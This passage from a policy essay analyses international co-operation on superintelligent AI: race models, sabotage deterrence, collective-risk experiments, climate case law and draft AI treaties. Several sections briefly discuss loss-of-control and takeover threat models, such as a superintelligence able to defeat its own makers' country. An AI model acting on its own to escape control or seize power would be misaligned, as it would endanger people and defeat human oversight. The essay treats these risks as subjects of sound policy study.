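| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

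Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of their own and each other's skill can do harm. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up, and when everyone's skill is public, a leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. They acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust harder to build. A treaty could limit both problems by opening laboratories to foreign inspectors, who could report whether a state was complying without revealing how good its engineers were.

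Unlike real AI developers, every team in this model knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A developer that underestimated how much cutting corners adds to the risk would probably cut more of them.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions, but argue that if they are true, racing threatens the security it is supposed to provide.

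A rival that understood the stakes would see the leading state's project to build superintelligence as a threat to its own existence, particularly if the system might disable its nuclear deterrent. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hoping to keep the war limited. The leading state would be safe from this only if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals expected to win. But the racing states already assume that their rivals understand superintelligence. So large a project is unlikely to stay secret, and if rivals expect to win, the race is close and the leading state might lose.

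The state might also lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat the country that made it, though they do not estimate how likely a loss of control is. A decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such a leap would leave the least time to develop new methods of control.

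Even a system that obeyed its operators would give a few of them enormous power over their fellow citizens. The race would force developers to build it quickly and secretly, with little democratic oversight, and could make a coup much easier. An American victory might therefore end American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman infer that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. They think an agreement covering all AI would fail because armies and businesses use the same systems, so inspecting one would expose the other. A superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish from ordinary AI, and neither the army nor the economy would depend on it before it was finished. They admit inspection would become harder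 if developers learned to train such a system on scattered or much smaller groups of computers.

The argument is persuasive about the dangers of a race, but it also depends on states having little to gain from winning. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security above all and do not seek domination for its own sake. A state that wanted domination would see much more to gain from winning, and so might one that only wanted permanent safety from its rivals, because a decisive military advantage would offer both. If states fear losing because the winner would gain that advantage, they could also want to win enough to bring back the prisoner's dilemma, unless they also think the risk of catastrophe is high.

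In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing has greater drawbacks and smaller benefits than its supporters claim, and favour co-operation combined with careful deterrence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is more pessimistic about stopping without an agreement, because once one participant commits to racing, the others feel unable to stop.

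### The case for racing

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owners complete military dominance, and he feared that an authoritarian government might use it to make its rule permanent. If somebody was going to build it, he wanted it to be a democracy. In October, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In November, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

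Some supporters treat the danger of losing control as a further reason to race. They argue that a country well ahead has time to slow down and test its systems, which a country with a close competitor lacks. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. When everyone's skill is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 produces a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 1 produces total safety. Supporters add that Washington could use a large lead to oversee an international safety regime.

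*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent totalitarian rule was reasonable, but argues that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. The paper also says he seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead. Once ahead, the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

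A state that plans to use its lead to work on safety must first win a large lead, and it may have to neglect safety to do so. If its lead is smaller, slowing down would shrink it. The case for racing is strongest when a rival will certainly develop the technology anyway but cannot catch up, yet in that situation the leading state has little need to hurry.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

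A different proposal would discourage racing with the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on the project and could go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and that the leading powers already face this threat from one another. They combine the threat with measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and with efforts by each state to strengthen its economy and armed forces through AI.

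The threat of sabotage lowers the expected value of racing. In the two-state example with a 10% risk and a 30% gain, racing alone was worth 1.17. If successful sabotage left the racer with 0.9, it would have to succeed about 63% of the time to make racing no better than holding back (0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 1.17 ≈ 1). A state with good intelligence and cyber weapons might achieve that rate. Uruguay could not, so its safety would depend on what larger powers chose to do.

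Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of an attack to deter states from seeking dominance. Three months earlier, Katzke and Futerman had described much the same behaviour as a reason to fear the race. They worry that a state would attack in the mistaken belief that it could keep the war limited.

Which of them is right depends partly on whether governments can agree on what would provoke an attack. The start of a bid for AI dominance is harder to recognise than a nuclear strike, because a data centre that trains a superintelligence may look much like one that trains a commercial system. A government might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Bombing the computers would also leave the researchers and their knowledge in place, so the attacker might have to strike again.

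Mutual sabotage also has a timing problem. If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to sabotage a project but less reason to, since they can keep up. A sudden improvement would give them a strong reason but very little time to act. Mutual sabotage might still give states a few years to negotiate, and its supporters can fairly say that rivals may resort to it whether or not anyone recommends it.

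### What happens when people play the game for money

Researchers have tested how people respond to a shared catastrophe, though they cannot run such experiments on superpowers. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, each player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left, and the experimenters spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it falls short, the players lose their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

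A player who contributes a fair share keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk of losing everything is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Selfish players therefore have no reason to contribute at 10% risk but a strong reason at 90%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that even at 90% risk, only about half of the groups reached the target.

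Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked whether it matters that nobody knows exactly where the catastrophe begins. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

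A fair share of 15 chips cost €6 and helped to save €15, so each student had good reason to buy a share if the other nine did. The groups avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 games with a known threshold. In each of the two failures, one student caused the catastrophe by breaking a pledge. In half of these games, students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, but this uncertainty did not make the groups less successful.

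In other games, a spinning wheel set the threshold at between 100 and 200 chips after the students had made their purchases. Within that range, each extra chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Once the cheap chips had run out, an extra chip cost €1. It was worth €0.20 to the buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05) and €2 to the ten students together. Buying it was therefore best for the group but not for a selfish member, so the unknown threshold had turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. On average, the groups proposed targets of about 167 chips and pledged nearly as many, but they bought fewer than 80. All 20 groups suffered catastrophe, which was already certain for 16 of them and at least 80% likely for the other four before the wheel was spun.

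In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how much the players knew about the threshold. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell tested whether a warning halfway through the game could help a group reach it. They had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds, with $40 each. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90% of their remaining money. The table gives results for ten groups in each condition, with success in the later experiment measured against the average threshold of $120.

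| Experiment | What players knew about the threshold | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014 | Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
| | 145–155 chips | 40% |
| | 140–160, 135–165 or 100–200 chips | 0% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Exactly $120 | 90% |
| | $0–240 throughout | 30% |
| | $0–240, then a warning that it was $84–156 | 40% |
| | $0–240, then a warning that it was $108–132 | 70% |

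The precise warning seems to have helped, since groups that received it contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than groups with no warning. But with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten warned groups reached $132, or $22 a player, the total that guaranteed safety.

These results bear on AI because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people can no longer control it. They suggest that research to locate that point might do more for co-operation than further descriptions of how terrible the catastrophe would be. But the losses in the experiments were small. With the 100–200 range, a student who stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15 would have had a selfish reason to buy even the expensive chips once the group had passed 100. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching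 catastrophes* that when avoiding a threshold is valuable enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Extinction might be bad enough to have this effect even with an uncertain threshold, if governments believed the danger was real and trusted one another to act.

Students can stand in for states only up to a point. They risked the price of a few meals, had equal means, and were told the rules and the odds. Unlike a president, they had no voters, generals or companies to satisfy. Some later games are a little more realistic. One gave the players unequal starting sums, and *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes another that divided 18 players into six "countries" of three.

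States also have tools that the students lacked, so the students' failures do not prove that states must fail. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Once most countries had joined, a country that stayed out lost more in trade than it saved by free riding. Barrett contrasts this treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which gave countries no comparable reason to join or comply. Anomaly adds that substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals were cheap, whereas cutting greenhouse gases was expensive.

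Also, a student who contributed nothing in the experiments saved a few euros but gained no power over the other players. The experiments therefore resemble climate change more closely than a race for superintelligence, and may make restraint over AI look easier than it is. The differences between conditions are probably better evidence about governments than the success rates are. Uncertainty about a threshold plausibly weakens co-operation between states too, but the experiments do not show that 70% of precise warnings would work.

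### Why rare catastrophes get little attention at home

Although the analysis so far treats each state as a single player, a state's view of the risk comes out of domestic politics, which tends to neglect catastrophes that have never happened. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, contrasts this neglect with the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies can recover from that if they see the damage and learn to co-operate. They get no such practice with rare catastrophes, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

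Wiener attributes the neglect to psychology as well as politics. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can remember an example, and nobody remembers an extinction. Their concern also does not grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths. The threat of punishment does little to deter the people responsible, since a large enough catastrophe might destroy the courts.

The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers such as plane crashes. Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes. (The self-selected Harvard audience was an exception, since it worried more about AI than researchers did.) A politician who spends money on preventing a rare catastrophe can then expect little thanks, because voters worry about it less than experts do and will never see the disaster that the money prevented.

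This neglect can change states' incentives to race. Suppose that a government's scientists put the risk from a new AI system at 5%, but its ministers act as though it were 1%. Racing alone would be worthwhile only for a gain of more than about 5.3% by the scientists' estimate, but for anything just over 1% by the ministers'. If the expected gain is 3%, the ministers will race even if they trust their rival to hold back, and the rival may feel forced to follow, however well it understands the danger.

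Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for precaution than uncertainty is. He also warns that a badly chosen precaution can replace one catastrophic risk with another. For example, a government that bombed a rival's data centres because it took the danger from AI seriously might start a nuclear war.

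## What each state owes when none can succeed alone

A government may accept the warnings about a technology and still object that it has no duty to prevent a catastrophe it cannot prevent. Most philosophers accept the principle behind this objection, "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

Under this principle, a state has no obligation to achieve a result it cannot secure alone, but it can still have an obligation of conduct. Uruguay cannot stop a foreign laboratory from making mirror life, but it can forbid the work at home, share what its scientists know and support a treaty. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), a state that takes reasonable and suitable measures to protect life has met its obligation even if those measures fail.

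A government can then argue that its own contribution, though possible, is too small to change the outcome and would waste its citizens' money. Climate lawyers call this the "drop in the ocean" defence, and three European courts have rejected it.

### How the courts answered the drop-in-the-ocean defence

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued its government for cutting greenhouse gas emissions too slowly. The lower courts ordered a cut of at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government accepted that climate change was dangerous and that it had to help reduce emissions, but it denied that human rights law required this figure. It said the Netherlands could not solve a global problem alone and that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on the world's temperature.

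The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019 and held that every state must do "its part". When several states pollute a river, each answers for its own discharge, and the court applied the same reasoning to the atmosphere. It added that any country could escape responsibility if it were allowed to point to its small share or to other countries' failures, and that all countries are most likely to contribute when none can use this excuse. The court also reasoned that "no reduction is negligible", because the world can release only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before warming becomes dangerous, and every tonne avoided leaves more of that amount unused.

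The court said governments should normally settle their shares among themselves, and judges should step in only in clear-cut cases, when a state falls below its minimum fair share. It could identify a minimum because climate scientists had published a range of 25–40% for developed countries in 2007, and successive climate conferences had endorsed it. No comparable figure exists for AI or dangerous biology, so a judge would find it much harder to determine a state's share.

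Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the same defence in *Neubauer* (2021). The court held that the state's duty to protect life covers the dangers of climate change. *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* (Bodle and Sina, 2021) explains that the court found the government had stayed within its wide discretion under that duty. The complainants won on another ground, because the Climate Change Act allowed such high emissions before 2030 that later cuts might severely restrict younger people's freedom.

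Germany produces about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide, and its constitutional court accepted that it could not stop global warming alone. The court concluded that the constitution's clause on protecting the environment therefore also requires Germany to seek an international solution. Germany must still cut its own emissions, partly because other countries are more likely to keep their promises if they trust Germany to keep its own. Writers on existential risk often assume that states must co-operate when none can succeed alone. The court found a legal basis for that duty, but only for Germany and under an environmental clause that does not obviously cover AI.

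In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little about climate change. The court found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. It rejected what it called the "drop in the ocean" argument, that one state's actions are too small to matter. A claimant only has to show that reasonable measures would have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that they would have prevented it.

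Winning such a case does not guarantee that the government will do much more. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* reports that the European body supervising the judgment asked Switzerland for another report in 2026 because the country had still not done enough to comply.

### When one defector is enough

A Dutch emissions cut helps a little whatever China does, but a state that refrains from making mirror life may achieve nothing unless others also refrain. Suppose that five states could each make a mirror bacterium, and that catastrophe will follow if even one of them does. If one state holds back and each of the other four is 90% likely to do the same, independently of the others, its restraint has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of preventing the catastrophe. If each of the four is only 50% likely to hold back, that chance falls to about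 6%.

The Dutch court's remark that no reduction is negligible therefore does not apply to such a technology. Its point about excuses still applies, and is arguably more important here, because a single state that excuses itself is enough to cause the disaster.

One state's restraint may still reduce the risk from AI. If each project carries an independent risk, closing one lowers the total somewhat even if the others continue. Restraint can also gain time, though perhaps only months if the United States paused alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

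But an American pause could also put a less careful developer in the lead, whereas a Dutch emissions cut doesn't make anyone else's emissions more harmful. A government that refuses to pause alone may therefore fear making things worse, which is a more serious reason than its small share. It has to show that its rival is less careful, since every government in a race could say this about the others.

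### The parts of the duty

Besides holding back, a state can study the danger and share what it learns, negotiate, help weaker states, and prepare in case prevention fails. What these steps involve depends on the state's position. The table uses AI as its example, but some of the measures would also help against engineered viruses.

| Part of the duty | Leading developer, such as the United States or China | Supplier of key inputs, such as the Netherlands | State with neither, such as Uruguay |
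|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain what happens at home | License the largest projects and stop the most dangerous | Refuse to sell chip-making machines to buyers who reject inspection | Keep developers from moving there to escape rules elsewhere |
| Find out and share information | Test new systems and tell other governments about dangerous results | Record where the machines go | Report incidents and contribute experts to joint panels |
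| Negotiate | Offer terms and accept inspection of its own projects | Use its exports to bring the leaders to talks | Join coalitions and support a treaty |
| Help weaker states | Pay for monitoring and share defences | Train inspectors | Work with its neighbours and say what help it needs |
| Prepare for failure | Practise shutting systems down | Plan an emergency halt to exports | Watch for outbreaks and keep essential services running without AI |

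Most of this is useful even if other states do nothing. A test that reveals a dangerous ability informs every government, and a stockpile of medicine is more valuable when no other state has shown restraint. The claim that acting alone is pointless applies mainly to restraint, so a government that relies on it is still responsible for the other duties in the table.

A state that leads in developing a dangerous technology owes the most, because it creates much of the risk and has the most power to reduce it. The Netherlands has unusual influence for its size because of ASML's chip-making machines. That influence might not last long if used, because a superpower that lost access to the machines would start building its own.

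### Fair shares and the slack that others leave

The Dutch court ordered the Netherlands to do its part. None of the three courts ordered a state to make up for what other states had failed to do, and philosophers disagree about whether states have that duty.

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone who can easily save a drowning child must do so, even if other people around the pond do nothing. Liam Murphy replied in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that helping others is a shared project, so nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their share. David Miller also argues that justice requires only a fair share, though he thinks people may have other reasons to do more. Anja Karnein objects that victims should not have to suffer because some of the people who owed them help refused to give it.

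Suppose ten equally rich states need to spend $100 billion on defences against engineered viruses, and two refuse to pay. On Murphy's view, the other eight owe $10 billion each. If $80 billion buys most of the protection, they can argue about whether anyone should provide the rest. But if the defences work only when complete, the eight get no protection unless they each pay $12.5 billion.

Paying the extra $2.5 billion would be unfair to the eight states. But their complaint is against the two governments that refused, and that unfairness is a poor reason to leave all ten populations unprotected, including their own. The eight can pay now and demand the money back later. This argument weakens as more states refuse. If nine refused, the last would have to pay ten times its share, and the others would have learned that somebody else will always pay.

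Taking up another state's slack is different when the duty is to hold back. A state that has already given up mirror life cannot make up for a neighbour that continues by holding back further. It can only persuade or pay the neighbour to stop, or put pressure on it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone owes restraint before others show it. Hobbes thought the laws of nature always bind a person's conscience but bind his actions only when it is safe to follow them, because someone who keeps promises when nobody else does makes himself prey to others. On this view, the United States has no duty to stop building dangerous AI until it can be confident that China will stop too.

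If every state waits for the others to go first, though, none of them ever has to stop. Hobbes avoided this result by also holding that everyone must seek peace as long as there is hope of it. For AI, this principle would give a government an unconditional duty to offer to stop if its rivals do and to accept inspection. It would have to stop once its rivals agreed.

Hobbes allowed people to use all the advantages of war to protect themselves if peace proved impossible. A government might cite this to justify racing, but the permission does not apply if racing makes its own people less safe. It also does not cover the risk to Uruguay, which would bear that risk despite not being in the race.

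The case for unconditional restraint is much stronger when a state gives up little by holding back alone, as with mirror life. For advanced AI, a conditional duty seems easier to defend, provided that the state makes a serious offer and does not set terms it knows its rival must refuse.

### Means against a state that refuses

If most states agree to stop and one carries on, the others can do many unfriendly things, such as ending aid or refusing visas, without special legal justification. They can also refuse to sell chips to that state unless a trade agreement forbids it. Stronger measures must meet stricter conditions.

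The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, and the threat does not have to be a war. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and it could do something similar for mirror life or dangerous AI. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so it cannot act against the United States or China, the two leading AI developers. Sanctions can also fail against weaker states. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite the sanctions the Council imposed after its 2006 test.

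A state injured by another's breach may take countermeasures, which are temporary suspensions of its own obligations to the offender, such as part of a trade treaty. Under the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, it must normally first ask the offender to comply and offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures too. The main limit for AI is that the target must already have broken a legal duty. A state that never signed an AI treaty can say that it has broken none, unless the customary duty to prevent harm covers the danger.

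The plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", even if the other side has committed no breach. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, to burn the oil leaking towards its coast. The International Law Commission discusses this as a possible case of necessity.

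Courts apply the plea of necessity strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of it to justify abandoning a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia. The court thought the environmental dangers too uncertain to count as imminent, although it said that a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain to happen. Hungary also had other ways to respond and had helped bring about the situation. A government that cited extinction from AI would struggle to show certainty, and one that had joined the race to develop AI would have contributed to the danger. The plea cannot justify an act of aggression.

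The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but far fewer accept a strike against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

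An AI project is even harder to describe as an armed attack, since its developers may intend no harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* nevertheless claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. It cites the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These examples show that states sometimes use such means, but they don't show that the law allows it. Treaty members could promise not to treat a strike on their own data centres as aggression, though lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent to force in advance. They could not waive the rights of a country that had not joined, and the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

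All these measures work least well against the states that matter most. An air strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and threats of sabotage carry a similar danger. A government's duty to oppose a reckless project therefore does not include every measure that might stop it.

### Proposed agreements on AI

If force is so limited, advocates of restraint have to design agreements that states will join and keep. Several groups have proposed such agreements for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews later plans and proposes a conditional treaty. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit large projects and could pause them if the risk became unacceptable.

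*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more gradual approach. As *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* explains, states that adopt a framework convention first accept general obligations, then specify them in later agreements called protocols. The proposed convention would cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks, which might attract poorer countries.

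The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. A third plan, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, would have countries that are not leading the race use trade to push the superpowers into an agreement.

| | Framework convention | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Middle-power agreement |
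|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | A core group adopts a safety protocol, which should later apply to every state | The United States and China lead a coalition | Members have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |
| What states must do | License riskier AI, confine very risky AI to a joint international laboratory, and ban AI that poses an extreme risk until it can be made safe | Ban large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Restrict AI trade with non-members and increase penalties together if they cross agreed red lines |
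| How others check | An international agency monitors compliance | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and each side's own intelligence | Members use a separate inspection system, such as the Institute's |

The Institute's draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. It would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Some models from 2025 were already over the upper limit, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

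To make cheating difficult, the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At half that speed, they would need about four years to reach the prohibited size of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only about two weeks to pass 10<sup>22</sup>, where a run needs approval. Somebody could therefore do one of these smaller runs without any inspector seeing it.

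Better methods would weaken these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> after four years. The Institute therefore also wants to restrict research, though it admits this is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers than to count chips.

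Another weakness of inspection is that the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft lets any member request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the host must give access within 24 hours once the Executive Council approves. But the Council decides by consensus, and these two states would initially be its only members. Each would therefore have to rely on its spies and on the routine monitoring of data centres to check on the other.

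The Institute's draft sets unusually severe rules for leaving. A state must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still face military action if it later tried to build superintelligence. By comparison, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea left it and went on to test a bomb. The draft's terms would make it hard for a state to leave in order to race to build superintelligence, but they might also stop cautious governments from joining. A framework convention could have much milder terms. The UN's climate convention, for example, lets a party leave on a year's notice once it has been bound for three years. A state that left the middle-power coalition would presumably face the trade restrictions it had helped to impose.

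The middle-power plan addresses states' fear of acting alone by requiring no one to impose costly measures until enough others have signed. The European Union and India together would just about meet both thresholds. After that, however, the United States could threaten members one at a time with tariffs or the loss of military protection, and the first to give in would suffer least. Even by the plan's own account, complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed total victory was close.

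Forethought, a research organisation, gives such countries almost the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and suggests that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States stay ahead of China and use its need for them as leverage. This might protect their influence if superintelligence can be controlled, but it would not protect them from one that can't.

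States might agree to a slowdown more easily than to a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 report that calls for a deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The slowdown would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Each country would keep its industry, and researchers would have more time to find out whether the systems can be controlled. Inspection would be harder than under a ban, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted progress from progress that was slightly too fast.

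### Looser institutions and the danger of a world authority

Some scholars doubt that one treaty could or should govern AI. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Governments already differ over how to regulate AI, and they have fought over the leadership of the UN agency for telecommunications. With several institutions, states that agree about testing could start on it before settling their arguments about military uses, and the failure of one institution would not end the others.

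The drawback is fragmentation, which the Carnegie Endowment thinks governments will have to manage. Companies can move to the country with the weakest rules, and governments can choose whichever forum suits them. These gaps are tolerable for sharing test results or helping poorer countries, because partial participation still does some good. They are much more serious for a ban that a single defector can defeat. It would make sense to use loose arrangements for most of the duty and reserve a strict, universal agreement for the few activities nobody should carry out.

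Even a narrow agreement needs someone to enforce it. Immanuel Kant, who wanted a federation of free states, warned in 1795 that a single world power would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Neighbouring states can shelter refugees from a national dictatorship and oppose its armies, but if a world authority came under the control of people who abused its power, there would be no outside state to do either, or to remove them.

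The Institute's draft partly justifies this worry. The United States and China could amend the agreement for every member without the others' consent. Officials would track AI researchers and could interview them about their work. The Institute replies that racing is more dangerous for liberty, because a few people, perhaps one to ten, could have unrivalled power if they controlled an obedient superintelligence. This is a good argument if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the world would have accepted the surveillance long before it needed to.

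Governments can reduce the danger by separating powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone, and it refers violations to the Security Council. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an atomic authority much more power. A time limit on the restrictions would help too. Under the Institute's draft, lifting them requires consensus, so either superpower could keep them in force long after the danger had passed. A temporary ban would be less likely to become permanent if it expired every ten years unless the members renewed it. However, one government could then end the ban by refusing to renew it.

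## What calling a risk existential changes

Proposed AI agreements would make governments accept inspections and limits on research that they would refuse for most other dangers. Advocates justify these demands by arguing that humanity's survival is at stake. To see what difference this makes, suppose a health ministry learns that a foreign laboratory might let a virus escape. If the virus could kill a few thousand people, the ministry would probably want solid evidence, leave the matter to the laboratory's own government, and rely on ordinary safety rules. If it could kill everyone, officials might act on weaker evidence, expect every government to help, and consider closing laboratories by decree.

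Calling the risk existential has changed how much evidence officials demand, who they think should act, and which means they will consider. Each change needs its own justification. Demanding less evidence is the easiest to defend. The German judges accepted this change in the collider case, and the title of *Big bang, low bar* summarizes it. But the size of a harm does not determine who should act, as the example of asteroids shows, and it is an even weaker guide to which means to use. When there is only slight evidence of an enormous danger, there is also only slight evidence that closing the laboratories would prevent any harm.

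### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Security scholars have a theory of how exceptional measures come to seem acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of a group known as the Copenhagen School, set it out in a 1998 book. They agreed with traditional scholars that security is about survival. But as E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* explains, they regarded existential threats as social constructs, which people create by talking about and treating something as a threat. Securitisation has five elements:

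1. A speaker, usually somebody with authority such as a president or a general, makes a claim about security.
2. The claim names a thing to be protected, traditionally the state.
3. The speaker says that something threatens its survival and that normal politics would be too slow or too weak to save it.
4. An audience whose support the speaker needs, such as a parliament or the voters, accepts this.
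5. The speaker can then take exceptional measures that the audience would otherwise have rejected, such as secret spending or detention without trial.

A speaker who does not persuade the audience has only attempted securitisation. Oliver Dowden's 2023 speech to the UN was at most an attempt, because the governments listening did not adopt emergency measures in response.

The theory does not determine whether a threat is real. An audience can accept an imaginary danger or ignore a real one, so the earlier questions about evidence remain.

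In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended securitisation theory to macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as humanity. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) examines the four cases that scholars have proposed: the Cold War, opposition to nuclear weapons, climate change and the "war on terror". When a macrosecuritisation succeeds, it dominates the security agendas of most states, and they come to see smaller disputes as part of it. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers treated civil wars in Angola and Vietnam as parts of one worldwide struggle.

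The fourth element, the audience, is harder to persuade at this scale. There is no world parliament, so the speaker must win over many governments, each of which answers to its own people. Vuori describes a state's attempt to do this as a bid for the position of a major power. The bid fails if other states feel no need to respond.

### One warning, two conclusions

Some warn that a company may soon build an AI system able to overpower any country's armed forces. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Leopold Aschenbrenner both expect superintelligence to be about this powerful, but they recommend opposite policies. The Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from a 2025 book whose title states its main claim, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

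| | To protect humanity | To protect the nation |
|---|---|---|
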